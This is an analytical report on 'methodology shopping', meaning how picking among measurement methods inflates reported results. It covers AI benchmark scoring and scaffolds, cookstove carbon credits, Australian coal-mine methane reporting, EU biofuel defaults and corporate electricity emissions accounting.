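With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, voting will almost always succeed with enough attempts. If the right answer still comes up 30% of the time but one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, voting will almost always fail. The pass@4 score is 0.76 in both cases. Across a benchmark, as the number of attempts grows, the voting score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, which may be higher or lower than its average single-attempt score.

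### Effort, limits and cost

Four attempts cost about four times as much as one. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and can stop at its first success, it needs an average of 1/0.30, or about 3.3, attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. It cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated cyberattacks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the test did not find the limit of the model's ability.

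Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs. A developer who tries both high and low effort can therefore get a higher score by choosing the lower setting.

Longer time limits may also add little. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of 642 tasks. It had already produced a passing patch on 65 of those 78, so more time could have raised its score by at most about 2 percentage points.

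A scaffold that raises the score can cost more or less to run. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, moving GPT-5.4 from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 points and cut its cost from $34 to $23. GLM-5.1 gained 13 points, but its cost rose from $13 to $21. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 1.5 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi, but used 2.6 million tokens per solved task instead of 1.3 million. When the higher-scoring scaffold costs more, a developer could truthfully advertise its score alongside the other scaffold's lower cost, even though no single run achieved both.

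### When a tailored scaffold is justified

OpenAI argues that a standard scaffold can understate a model's abilities. GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves relevant information as the history grows. An evaluator who left out compaction would underestimate the model, which is a serious error when testing whether it is dangerous. Customers also use models in tuned scaffolds, so a programmer who works in Claude Code will learn more from a model's score there than from its score in a research scaffold.

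Whether this justifies a free choice depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If the claim is that a system can complete a certain kind of task, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup and disclosing the scaffold and budget. Trying several scaffolds and reporting the best result is then reasonable, because the claim is about the best result. If the claim is that one model outperforms another, OpenAI recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance. A company that tunes a scaffold for its own model and compares the result with rivals' results in a standard scaffold has evidence for the first claim but not the second.

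Companies can also compare tuned systems if they say so. The Scale Labs leaderboard for the corrected SWE-Bench Pro lists Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at 99.40% and Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent at 99.22%. The one-task difference could come from either the model or the scaffold.

Choosing the best scaffold can inflate even a claim about capability if the company chooses the scaffold and reports the score on the same tasks. By the best-of-k formula, the best of three equally good scaffolds will score up to 0.85 standard errors too high on average. The company can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. It should also use a scaffold that the relevant users could have. A score from software that customers cannot obtain is a poor guide to the results they will get, although it may still show what a well-equipped attacker could do.

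A shared scaffold can also favor some models over others. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a common scaffold for coding comparisons. In *When Agents Fail*, that choice would have given Qwen3.6 its best score on the 45 SWE-bench tasks and Kimi K2.7 its worst. Readers could see this difference if evaluators ran every model in the same set of scaffolds and published all the scores.

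## Cookstove credits and the choice of method and registry

Projects that distribute efficient cookstoves had earned about 78.9 million credits by May 2023. Researchers have compared the credits from each of the main methods with independent estimates of the emissions avoided, so we can examine whether developers favoured methods that award more credits.

### From saved wood to credits

The calculation starts with the fuel that households used before the project. As Clean Cooking Alliance's *A Call to Action Delivering Responsible Carbon Finance* (2024) explains, the developer has to establish both the amount and the mix of fuels. For a stove that burns wood more efficiently, a simplified formula is

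credits per stove = wood saved × share of stoves in use × share of cooking on the new stove × non-renewable share × emission factor

"Wood saved" is what a household would save if it did all its cooking on the new stove. Some households abandon the new stove, and many others keep cooking some meals on the old one, a practice called stacking. The non-renewable share is the fraction of the wood harvest that exceeds regrowth. Only that fraction counts because new trees reabsorb the carbon dioxide from the rest. The emission factor converts tonnes of wood into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

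The table applies the formula to two sets of invented inputs.

| Input | Cautious | Optimistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood burned before the project (tonnes a year) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Wood saved by a full switch | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Stoves in use | 60% | 85% | 1.4 |
| Cooking on the new stove | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Non-renewable share | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| Emission factor (tonnes per tonne of wood) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
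| **Credits per stove each year** | **0.12** | **1.54** | **12.6** |

With 10,000 stoves, the developer would earn about 1,200 credits a year from the cautious inputs and 15,400 from the optimistic ones. The non-renewable share is the only input that more than doubles.

Charcoal adds another multiplier, because producers burn off much of the wood when they make it. Older methods let developers assume that making a tonne of charcoal took six tonnes of firewood. In 2022 a United Nations panel cut the default to four, which reduces the estimated wood savings by a third.

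The methods differ most in how they measure stove use. AMS-II-G, a method from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, relies on surveys, which by default ask whether a household used the new stove in the last week or month. If the household says yes, the developer can claim credits as if it had cooked only on that stove for the whole one- or two-year period, with a discount if the household also reports using the old stove. The surveyors work for the developer, and households may give the answers they think the surveyors want.

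Gold Standard's most versatile method, TPDDTEC, requires a kitchen performance test, in which field staff weigh the fuel that a sample of households uses over several days. This is more reliable than asking households how much fuel they use, but people may use the new stove more while someone is watching. Gold Standard's metered method instead takes the new stove's energy use from meters or fuel sales and calculates how much fuel the old stove would have needed for the same cooking, so an unused stove earns no credits. If an electric stove with an efficiency of 85% uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year, a wood fire with an efficiency of 15% would have needed 300 × 0.85/0.15, or 1,700 kilowatt-hours, which is about 390 kilograms of wood.

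### The same stove under several methods

Freeman and Zerriffi (2014) published an early comparison of cookstove credits under different methods. Jena, Vernekar and colleagues (2024) recalculated the credits for an induction stove in Ghana under different methods, including CLEAR, which was still a draft. They used cooking diaries from 69 households, fuel measurements from 128 and repeated cooking tests of 13 dishes, and held the electricity use, the non-renewable share and the grid's emission factor constant.

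| Method | Tonnes of CO2 per stove |
|---|---|
| Gold Standard metered, by stove efficiency | 0.64 |
| Gold Standard metered, by energy per kilogram of food | 1.99 |
| Gold Standard TPDDTEC, kitchen tests | 2.58 |
| CLEAR draft, cooking tests | 2.64 |
| CLEAR draft, kitchen tests, with or without meters | 3.19 |

The highest result is five times the lowest, and two options within the metered method differ by a factor of three. The first option compares how efficiently the old and new stoves heat water, and the second compares how much energy they need to cook real dishes. Traditional charcoal stoves used 9.93 megajoules per kilogram of food and the induction stove used 0.72, a ratio of almost 14. The efficiency ratio is much smaller. For example, it would be 3.4 if the induction stove were 85% efficient and the charcoal stove 25%.

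Jena and colleagues argue that the water test understates what an induction stove saves, because cooks can control its heat precisely. If they are right, a developer who picks the second option gets a better measurement as well as more credits. The rules allow that option only for devices whose efficiency is hard to determine because of features such as pressure, and developers disagreed about whether induction stoves qualify. Jena and colleagues recommend allowing it for more devices and raising the default emission factor for charcoal, which would also increase credits. They work for AGS Carbon Advisory, which advises carbon projects and trades credits.

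The comparison leaves out the main advantage of metering. Every method used the same figure for electricity use, so the table doesn't show how many extra credits a developer might gain from a survey that overstates that use. The researchers also had to estimate how much households kept using their other stoves.

The study's background is some of the most direct evidence that developers compare methods by their results. MECS (2024), a research programme funded by UK aid, reports that developers questioned the metered method partly because of its "apparently lower results for credit levels". MECS then formed a working group of developers and consultants and commissioned the comparison. Developers evidently noticed that the metered method gave fewer credits, but this doesn't show that any of them rejected it for that reason.

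### Over-crediting in 51 projects

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined 51 projects in 25 countries. They first reproduced each project's own calculation exactly, which limited the sample to projects that published enough detail. They then replaced doubtful inputs with values from published research and drew uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. The projects had received 26.7 million credits, 9.2 times the roughly 2.9 million that the recalculation supported (95% interval 7.0 to 11.5).

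That ratio gives large projects more weight. The average of the individual project ratios was 27.6, because a small project with an extreme ratio counts as much as a large one in that average. When the researchers applied the ratio for each combination of method and stove to all credits issued under the five methods, they got an overall ratio of 10.6.

The largest single source of over-crediting was the non-renewable share. Correcting it alone would have reduced credits by a factor of 1.7. The factor was 1.5 for charcoal conversion and 1.4 each for fuel consumption, the share of stoves in use and the share of cooking done on them. Emission factors led to too few credits, because the UN methods assumed that households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. That assumption was a workaround for an early ban on crediting reduced deforestation. All the single-factor ratios multiply to about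 4.6, half the overall figure of 9.2. The two figures don't have to match, because different projects had different combinations of errors.

The next table breaks the result down by method and adds the figures from an earlier version of the study, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya's *Cooking the books* (2023), which covered 36 projects.

| Method and new stove | Projects | Credits issued ÷ credits supported (95% interval) | 2023 version |
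|---|---|---|---|
| AMS-II-G, firewood | 13 | 23.5 (0–49.3) | 7.9 |
| AMS-II-G, charcoal | 3 | 21.0 (12.7–29.4) | 26.3 |
| Gold Standard simplified, firewood | 9 | 19.8 (2.5–37.2) | 12.5, combined with TPDDTEC |
| TPDDTEC, firewood | 9 | 8.9 (0–26.9) | 12.5, combined with simplified |
| TPDDTEC, charcoal | 7 | 8.6 (4.5–12.8) | 2.5 |
| TPDDTEC, bottled gas | 4 | 5.9 (0–16.3) | 8.3 |
| AMS-I-E, ethanol | 4 | 5.4 (3.2–7.6) | 2.6 |
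| Gold Standard metered, wood pellets | 3 | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) | 1.3 |

The published counts add up to 52, one more than the sample size. The ranking of most methods is uncertain because their intervals are wide and several ranks changed between versions. Firewood projects under AMS-II-G looked better than those under Gold Standard's methods in 2023 but worse in 2024.

The metered method had the best result both times, partly because the researchers regarded metering as reliable and accepted its figures for stove use without correction. None of the three metered projects had issued credits yet, so the ratio of 1.5 comes from forecasts in project documents. Meters should prevent exaggerated claims about stove use, but these projects had not yet produced evidence of how well meters do so in practice.

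Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) report in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* that 11% of cookstove credits represent real reductions. This matches the figure of one credit in 9.2 but does not independently confirm it, because two of the cookstove researchers, Gill-Wiehl and Haya, also co-wrote the systematic assessment.

### Whether developers favoured the generous options

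The project counts in the table do not measure each method's popularity, because the researchers chose large projects under each method. Their sample contained 46% of the credits issued under Gold Standard's methods, 25% of those issued under AMS-II-G and 40% of the total. If almost no credits were issued under other methods, Gold Standard's methods accounted for roughly 70% of credits and AMS-II-G for roughly 30%. Rounding alone could put the Gold Standard share anywhere between two-thirds and three-quarters.

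The method with the highest ratios was therefore common, but it did not dominate the market. Gold Standard released its metered method only in October 2021, so the small number of metered projects does not show that developers avoided metering. Developers may also have had few methods to choose from, because AMS-II-G and Gold Standard's simplified method cover only stoves that burn wood, charcoal or other biomass, and both limit a project's size.

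The ranking test described earlier requires each project's result under every method it could have used. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues instead compared each project's credits with one independent estimate. The resulting ratios reflect the developers' inputs and the project locations as well as the method's rules, so a firewood project's ratio would not necessarily fall from 23.5 to 8.9 if it moved from AMS-II-G to TPDDTEC.

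The evidence of favourable selection is better for choices made within the methods. Every project used a higher non-renewable share than the one in the researchers' main published source, by a factor that ranged from 1.1 to 16.4 and averaged 3.0. Developers could generally calculate the share with a UN tool or accept a default of 30%, and rarely chose the default. If the tool gives 90%, a developer who uses it gets three times as many credits as one who accepts 30%.

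Gill-Wiehl and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' incentives, because better values had been available for eight years. The pattern fits that explanation, but it could also have arisen because developers thought 30% was too low for their area or because consultants used the tool by habit. The tool overstates how much wood is non-renewable, so even a developer who used it without comparing alternatives would have received too many credits.

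Some projects had records of fuel purchases but did not use them to calculate their credits. Cost is a weak explanation because the developers had already collected the data. However, the records might have been incomplete, and a developer could have ignored them without knowing whether they would raise or lower the number of credits.

### What practitioners dispute

The Project Developer Forum, an industry group, objects to the comparison with published research. It says households use stoves more in carbon projects because developers lose income if households stop using them, according to *Ensuring the credibility of clean cookstoves carbon credits* (2024), an article from SustainCERT, a company that verifies credits. Projects that relied on surveys reported that 86% of stoves were in use and that households cooked 98% of meals on them, while the researchers used 58% and 52%, taken from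 the literature.

Gill-Wiehl replies that the literature covers similar settings and shows that high use is hard to achieve. The forum's explanation is more convincing for metered projects, which lose credits whenever a household stops cooking on the stove, than for survey-based projects, which can keep their credits as long as households report using it. Sensors on a random sample of stoves in credited projects would be a more direct test than research on other projects.

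Gold Standard argues that its projects' average savings of 2.4 to 3.2 tonnes per stove per year match the academic evidence. The studies it cites put savings at roughly 1 to 4 tonnes a year, and it considers savings a tenth as large, 0.1 to 0.4 tonnes, inconsistent with the evidence. Some of these studies support its projects' average. One measured average savings of 3.1 tonnes per household, even though only 39% of the wood was non-renewable. But another estimated only 1.5 tonnes a year, or 7.5 tonnes over five years.

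Part of the disagreement may come from what each figure counts. Suppose a stove saves 3 tonnes in a household that cooks everything on it. If only 58% of distributed stoves are in use and they cook 52% of meals, the average saving across all distributed stoves is about 0.9 tonnes. The researchers' rounded estimates for TPDDTEC imply about 0.4 tonnes a year for firewood stoves and 1.1 for charcoal stoves.

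Gold Standard also says it tightened its methods in October 2021, adding caps on baseline fuel and stove use. The change matters for newer credits, but most credits on the market came from earlier versions of the methods, and the study assessed credits regardless of version.

The non-renewable share is still disputed. Gold Standard says experts have not agreed on it, and the developer forum argues that households burn more wood than the study assumes, which would raise the share. Gill-Wiehl answers that her values come from the literature and allow for regrowth. Calyx Global's *The Cookstove Debate* (2024) describes overestimating the share as the main way projects over-credit.

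Other practitioners accept that over-crediting is common but reject the proposed solution. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want carbon markets to fund only stoves that meet the World Health Organization's definition of clean, and to prioritize metered projects that replace wood with other fuels. Roth, Masera and colleagues, in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, object that metering may not work for wood that people collect themselves. In Malawi, about 85% of rural households rely on collected firewood, so the proposal could cut the poorest off from carbon finance. Calyx Global considers metering the most accurate approach but says it doesn't suit most rural project areas, and recommends kitchen tests in the meantime.

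Gill-Wiehl and colleagues respond that developers who cannot afford meters or kitchen tests can use cautious values from the literature for free. They add that cleaner fuels need carbon finance most, because households have to keep buying them. Their response answers the objection about measurement costs but not the one about exclusion. If cautious values leave a firewood project with a tenth of the credits, the project may no longer be able to pay for the stoves.

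Both the choice of how to measure fuel use and the choice of non-renewable share could look like methodology shopping. A developer whose customers collect firewood has a practical reason to use surveys or kitchen tests instead of meters, even if they give more credits. The developer has no such reason to avoid a lower non-renewable share, because using it requires no equipment or fieldwork.

### Registries, verifiers and the writers of methods

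The choice of method does not always determine the registry. Verra accepts UN methods, so a developer who preferred the UN's AMS-II-G could take it to Verra, although by 2024 Verra required developers to combine it with VMR0006, its own revision. Verra's *Statement on new cookstoves study* (2024) objects that the study reviewed only Gold Standard and UN methods, but these included methods that Verra accepts, and the study covered projects registered with either Verra or Gold Standard.

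Registries typically charge a fee for each credit they issue. At a hypothetical fee of 20 cents, a registry would collect $20,000 from a project that earns 100,000 credits, but $60,000 if a more generous method gave the same project 300,000. Registries therefore have a financial reason to approve generous methods, and one with stricter methods may lose projects to competitors. But registries also depend on buyers' trust, so approving worthless credits could eventually cost them more than they gained in fees.

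Developers also hire the verifiers who check their projects, so a strict verifier risks losing the next contract. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues suggest that this may conflict with an international standard requiring verifiers to be impartial. Even an independent verifier would have to accept a lenient method that the registry had approved, so the conflict matters more when the rules require judgment, such as deciding whether a survey was good enough.

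Companies in the market sometimes write the methods. According to Verra's *Energy Efficiency and Fuel Switch Measures in Thermal Applications* (2023), C-Quest Capital developed the first two versions of VMR0006, which Verra approved in 2020 and 2021. Gold Standard's *Reduced emissions from cooking and heating*, the text of TPDDTEC, acknowledges contributors from ClimateCare and Impact Carbon, along with researchers from Oxford University and the Berkeley Air Monitoring Group. People who run projects know what field staff can measure, so their involvement can improve a method, but it can also give a company influence over rules that determine its income. Researchers could test whether that influence distorts methods by comparing the credits a company's projects receive under a method it helped write with those that similar projects run by others receive.

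The evidence on switching is limited. None of the cookstove studies discussed here compares projects' credits before and after a move to another registry or method. These studies also do not compare registries' protocols for carbon removal.

Comparing a project's credits before and after a change of method can also misstate the effect of the change. Suppose a project earns 100,000 credits a year, switches method and then earns 180,000. If it distributed 50% more stoves in the same year, the old method would have given it about 150,000, so the new method accounts for about 30,000 of the 80,000 extra credits. Researchers would need to recalculate the later year's credits under both methods. They would also need to know whether the developer chose to switch, since a registry may withdraw the old method or require a new one.

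### Ratings and prices

Ratings of carbon credits offer another way to check how much the method matters. In *Quality*, Ricketts, Ramesh and Low (2023) of BeZero, which sells such ratings, examined nearly 300 projects that used more than 70 methods. Ratings varied within each of the ten most common methods, none of which was for cookstoves.

One of the company's examples is ACM0002, a method for renewable power that lets developers fix the grid's emission factor at the start or update it every year. One project had fixed a factor well below the grid's later emissions, which made its credits conservative. Another had fixed a factor that turned out too high. Fixing the factor can help or hurt a developer, who may not know which when making the choice. The company has an interest in concluding that buyers need to assess each project separately, but its examples are consistent with the cookstove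 evidence that choices within a method can matter as much as the choice of method.

Registries also specialise. In BeZero's sample, Gold Standard concentrated on household devices, while Verra and Plan Vivo, a smaller programme, focused on nature projects. A cookstove developer may choose Gold Standard for its suitable methods and experienced staff, without comparing how many credits each registry would issue.

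Methodology shopping is profitable only if buyers don't discount the credits enough to offset the larger number issued. In the Ghana comparison, 10,000 induction stoves would earn 6,400 credits under the strictest option and 31,900 under the most generous. If the strict credits sold for $15 each, the generous ones would bring in more money at any price above about $3.

Buyers do respond to doubts about quality. Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *We know the VCM is in need of reform*, an editorial from a price-reporting firm, reported that 2020 credits from Gold Standard's African cookstove projects had lost almost 46% of their value in the months after the first version of the study appeared. Other market news may have contributed, and the fall covered a broad category of credits, so it doesn't show that buyers distinguished between strict and lenient methods within that category. SustainCERT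 reports that demand later began to recover and that people in the industry hoped higher-quality credits would earn a premium. MECS's *Why metered carbon credits matter for clean cooking* reports that the first cookstove project to receive an "A" rating from BeZero used the metered method. Such a rating would discourage methodology shopping only if it raised the price enough to make up for the smaller number of credits the metered method yields.

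## Company and facility reports under alternative tiers and conventions

Companies and industrial sites also report their emissions to regulators, investors and customers. They can often choose between a generic emission factor and a site-specific estimate, and they have two ways of counting emissions from the electricity they buy.

### From national tiers to site reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, sorts methods for national emissions inventories into three tiers. Tier 1 multiplies the amount of an activity by an international default factor, Tier 2 uses factors for the country or region, and Tier 3 relies on detailed models or measurements, often from individual sites. *How an accounting shift could conceal millions of tonnes* (Wright, 2024), a report for the clean-energy think tank Ember, gives the IPCC default for a surface coal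 mine 60 metres deep as 2 cubic metres of methane per tonne of coal. Over a century, that much methane causes about as much warming as 0.038 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Schemes for individual sites adapt these tiers and often let the site choose among them. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes up to four methods for each source of emissions in Australia's reporting scheme. Method 1 typically uses a default factor, Methods 2 and 3 use increasingly detailed site data, and Method 4 monitors emissions directly. Higher methods are more accurate in principle but take more work. When they are optional, however, they attract sites whose reported emissions they would lower, as in the earlier model of factories choosing between a default and a measurement.

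### Which coal mines changed method

Underground coal mines measure methane at their ventilation shafts. In an open-cut mine, gas escapes from the whole pit, so the operator has to estimate emissions. Under Method 1, the operator multiplies the amount of coal it mines by an emissions factor for the state. Under Method 2, it drills boreholes, has the gas in the samples tested, and builds a three-dimensional model of the gas underground. Each year it estimates how much of that gas mining released. Method 3 works the same way but sets stricter standards.

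In the year to June 2023, 37 sites used Method 1, 39 used Method 2 and none used Method 3. The emissions an operator reports can affect its costs under the Safeguard Mechanism, which sets a baseline for each large industrial site. Sites that exceed their baselines must hand in credits, and those that stay below can earn them.

Whether Method 1 or Method 2 gives a coal mine lower reported emissions depends partly on the state. Method 1's default factor is 0.061 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per tonne of coal in New South Wales and 0.031 in Queensland. Suppose a mine produces 10 million tonnes of coal and would report 450,000 tonnes of emissions under Method 2. Switching from Method 1 would lower its reported emissions by 160,000 tonnes in New South Wales but raise them by 140,000 tonnes in Queensland.

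Operators' choices are consistent with these incentives. Wright cites an estimate by the Climate Change Authority, a government advisory body, that operators used Method 1 to calculate about 75% of reported coal-mine methane in Queensland and 25% in New South Wales. In a passage quoted by IEEFA (2024), an energy research institute, the authority had noted that the higher default in New South Wales might encourage operators there to use higher methods. The percentages are shares of emissions, not mines, and planning rules or geology could also explain some of the difference between the states.

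The mines with published histories show how much a switch can change the result.

| Mine | State | First year of Method 2 | Change in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter Valley Operations | New South Wales | About 2016 | Annual emissions fell by about 600,000 tonnes |
| Maules Creek | New South Wales | 2020–21 | Annual emissions fell from 840,834 to 304,625 tonnes |
| Caval Ridge | Queensland | 2021–22 | Methane per tonne of coal fell by about 90% |
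| Hail Creek | Queensland | 2023–24 | Methane per tonne of coal at least doubled |

Maules Creek's owner attributed the fall to the new method. At Caval Ridge, total reported emissions halved even though the mine produced a million tonnes more coal. Wright estimates that the first three mines together reported about 8.5 million tonnes less in emissions than they would have under Method 1. He found no mine that had clearly chosen a higher estimate.

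Wright's most striking comparison is for the Carmichael mine in Queensland, whose estimate was 135 times lower than the state default. This is weaker evidence because the estimate came from a 2012 environmental assessment, and IEEFA found that the mine used Method 1 in its 2023–24 report.

Hail Creek was the first clear exception to the pattern. IEEFA calculates that its methane per tonne of coal rose to more than 3.5 times the default. *Declining emissions in Australia’s coal sector mask growing offset use*, a later Ember report by Setiawan and Aghdasi (2026), puts the figure for the same year at about twice the default. The mine's owner, Glencore, switched methods before the law required it to, which counts against the idea that operators always pick the lower number. But aircraft surveys had already found far more methane at the mine than it had reported.

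A year later, Hail Creek's reported emissions fell by 38% on similar production, and it earned credits worth about A$9 million. Setiawan and Aghdasi suggest that Method 2's lower emissions factor explains the fall. Their figures make this doubtful, because the new intensity of 0.041 is still above the Queensland default, so the mine would apparently have reported even less under Method 1. A new gas model, or mining in a less gassy part of the pit, could lower an estimate without a change of method.

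### What the choices reveal about motive

Cost could explain why some operators stayed on Method 1. The government estimated that moving 21 mines to a higher method would cost A$80–100 million, or about A$4–5 million each. Inexperience could also be a reason, but it is a poor explanation for the roughly 40% of those mines whose owners already used Method 2 elsewhere.

The savings can be much larger than the cost. Wright estimates that Caval Ridge would report about 460,000 tonnes a year less under Method 2 than under Method 1. If the owner needed one fewer A$35 credit for each of those tonnes, it would save about A$16 million a year. This is close to an upper limit, because the regulator may also adjust the baseline. Hunter Valley Operations and Caval Ridge switched before the 2023 reforms tightened the Safeguard Mechanism, when the financial gain was probably smaller.

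South Walker Creek in Queensland may be a case in the other direction. IEEFA reports that the mine stayed on the state default, although its owner said it had enough methane to run a 20-megawatt power station for 15 years. The owner therefore knew the site held a lot of gas, but this does not show that the owner compared the two results. It could also have been waiting for the deadline.

### Whether the state defaults were too high

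Operators can reply that the default was wrong for their mines. The government accepts that gas content varies within a coal basin, so a state average will overstate emissions at some sites. Glencore calls Method 2 the most accurate regulated method available for these emissions. The consultancy SLR argues in its response to the latest proposals that Method 2 should stay flexible because basins, geology and mine designs differ.

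This explains why low-gas mines would switch first, but it is less convincing once every mine has switched, because accurate site estimates should then average close to an accurate state default. IEEFA reports that all open-cut mines in New South Wales now use Method 2 and that their reported methane per tonne of coal is 80% below the default. Either the default was about five times too high or the site estimates are too low.

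Satellite data support the second explanation. An analysis by Ember and the data company Kayrros found that open-cut mines in the state emitted four to six times as much methane as their operators estimated, according to GreenTech Lead's *Australia’s coal mine methane emissions 40% higher than official estimates*. If the operators' estimates are one-fifth of the default, the satellite result is 80% to 120% of the default, so the old default may have been about right on average. The result is uncertain because the analysts studied clusters of mines and had to separate open-cut emissions from underground ones. Ember also campaigns for cuts in coal methane.

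Method 2 could underestimate emissions even if operators follow it correctly. University of Wollongong researchers found that its rules for "low-gas zones" assume too little gas, partly because the threshold for detecting gas is too high. Operators can build a model from as few as three boreholes, according to Wright, and one mine used samples that its previous owner had collected 12 years before mining began. At BHP's Mount Arthur mine, the state environmental regulator said correcting for nitrogen in the samples would roughly double the estimate. The corrected figure was still 93% below the default, and the regulator was not confident it was suitable either.

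The Clean Energy Regulator's *NGER thematic audit program* examined seven operators that had used Method 2. The auditors found no problems with boreholes, sampling or the construction of gas models. Four operators had made other errors, at least one of which overstated emissions, but none had to correct past data. The audits are good evidence against widespread cheating, but they do not show whether Method 2 is accurate, because auditors check compliance with the method's rules and do not measure the methane above the mine.

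In Queensland, the default seems too low for some mines. Aircraft surveys found that Hail Creek emitted about six times as much methane as it reported in 2022 and four to five times as much in 2023. The mine was then using Method 1, so the results are evidence against the default, not Method 2. The researchers drew the same conclusion in a University of New South Wales announcement carried by Medianet (2025) and supported a move to mine-specific models. Setiawan and Aghdasi also cite a preprint in which aircraft measurements across part of the Bowen Basin were 3.6 times the reported emissions from open-cut mines.

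Letting mines choose their method freely is especially harmful because gassy mines can use a default that is too low for them, while other mines can use site estimates that may also be too low.

The effect of switching methods on total reported emissions is uncertain. RenewEconomy, an energy news site, covered an analysis which found that reported emissions fell by 65% to 70% after mines switched from state defaults (Method 1) to Method 2, and that the industry's total would be 10.6 million tonnes higher under the defaults. The regulator's figures for 2022–23 imply a smaller difference. Open-cut mines reported 6.5 million tonnes of methane emissions that year, about 3 million (45.9%) of them under Method 2. If switching had cut the Method 2 figure by 65% to 70%, those mines would have reported about 5.5 to 7 million tonnes more under Method 1. Later switches and changes in output or defaults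 might account for some of the gap.

### How Australia narrowed the choice

In 2024 the government decided to phase out Method 1 for open-cut mines under the Safeguard Mechanism. Mines that had produced more than 10 million tonnes of coal in 2022–23 had to use Method 2 or 3 from 1 July 2025, and the rest from 1 July 2026. The regulator can grant an extension to an operator that has made reasonable efforts but missed the deadline for reasons outside its control. Smaller mines outside the mechanism can still use Method 1, but they produced only about 8% of the emissions reported using that method.

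The change stops gassy mines in Queensland from using a default that understates their emissions. It also requires mines to use site-based estimates (Method 2), even where these are too low and the default would give a higher figure. Operators still choose where to drill and when to update their models, subject to industry guidelines and independent peer review. The Climate Change Authority had also recommended an urgent review of Method 2, and critics wanted that review done before the change.

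That review was still under way when the government consulted on further changes in April and May 2026. DCCEEW (2026), the federal climate department, proposed a newer standard for testing gas samples under Method 2. The government has since amended the rules on coal-mine emissions, and most of the changes apply from the 2026–27 reporting year. A separate panel is studying how to measure methane from the air, and the Climate Change Authority's *Fossil methane* (2026) warns that better methods may change reported emissions. Until operators can compare site models with reliable measurements from above, the phase-out will make their methods more uniform but won't ensure that the results are correct.

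The national inventory uses site estimates only when enough mines in a basin have supplied them, and otherwise keeps the default to avoid possible bias. A few low-gas mines can therefore lower their own reported emissions by switching to site estimates without lowering the national total.

### Default and actual values for biofuels

The European Union's Renewable Energy Directive gives biofuel producers a similar choice but sets many of the defaults deliberately high. For biodiesel made from rapeseed, the default is 50.1 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule of fuel, made up of 32.0 for growing the crop, 16.3 for processing and 1.8 for transport. The processing figure is about 40% above the directive's estimate of typical emissions, which gives efficient producers a reason to calculate their own.

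The directive compares each biofuel with a fossil fuel that emits 94 grams per megajoule, so the rapeseed default represents a saving of 47%. To count towards EU targets, a biofuel must save at least 50%, or 65% if the plant began operating in 2021 or later. A producer of rapeseed biodiesel cannot qualify with the full default and has to replace at least part of it with calculated values. Biodiesel from used cooking oil has a default saving of 84%, so its producers can qualify using the default alone.

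Producers can also combine actual and default figures. Suppose a plant's actual processing emissions are 10 grams and its farmers emit 38 grams, compared with the default of 32. If the producer uses actual figures for both steps and the default for transport, the total is 49.8 grams, a saving of 47%, and the fuel fails. If it uses the default for farming instead, the total is 43.8 grams, a saving of 53%, which is enough for an older plant.

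Germany provides some evidence of how producers respond when a lower emissions figure is worth more. In 2015 it replaced a requirement that fuel suppliers sell a set amount of biofuel with a requirement that they cut emissions. The average emissions saving reported for biofuels then rose from about 70% in 2015 to about 81% in 2017, according to the federal agriculture agency. Suppliers may have bought cleaner fuels or made their calculations more favourable, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

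### Two figures for the same electricity

Companies reporting emissions from purchased electricity can lead with either the location-based figure, which uses the grid average, or the market-based figure, which uses their contracts and certificates.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it buys renewable certificates for 90% of the electricity, it counts the emissions from that share as zero under the market-based method. The remaining 10 GWh produce 4,000 tonnes at the grid average, so the market-based figure is a tenth of the location-based one.

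Strictly, the company should use the residual mix for the uncovered 10 GWh, which is the average emissions rate of electricity that nobody has claimed through certificates. Otherwise two parties count the same clean power. Suppose the whole grid supplies 1,000 GWh and emits 400,000 tonnes, and one company holds certificates for 100 GWh from the grid's existing wind farms. If it reports zero and everyone else uses the grid average, their reports add up to only 360,000 tonnes. The others would have to use a residual mix of 0.44 kilograms per kilowatt-hour to make the total correct.

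The market-based method sometimes gives a higher figure than the location-based method. Norway's grid runs almost entirely on hydropower, but producers sell many of the certificates abroad, so its residual mix is far dirtier than its grid average. A Norwegian company without certificates would report lower emissions by headlining its location-based figure. Researchers could test for methodology shopping by checking whether Norwegian companies are more likely to headline the location-based figure than companies on coal-heavy grids.

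Neither the location-based nor the market-based method directly measures how much a purchase changes emissions. Paying for a new wind farm may cut emissions without lowering a company's location-based figure much, while buying cheap certificates from an old hydroelectric dam can lower its market-based figure without causing anyone to generate more clean power.

Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, examined companies that had pledged to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. The companies' reported electricity emissions fell fast enough from 2015 to 2019 to fit a 1.5°C pathway. Without the reductions claimed through renewable energy certificates, the decline was too slow for that pathway and only barely fast enough for one well below 2°C. If the trend continued, 42% of the promised reductions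 in electricity emissions would not happen in practice.

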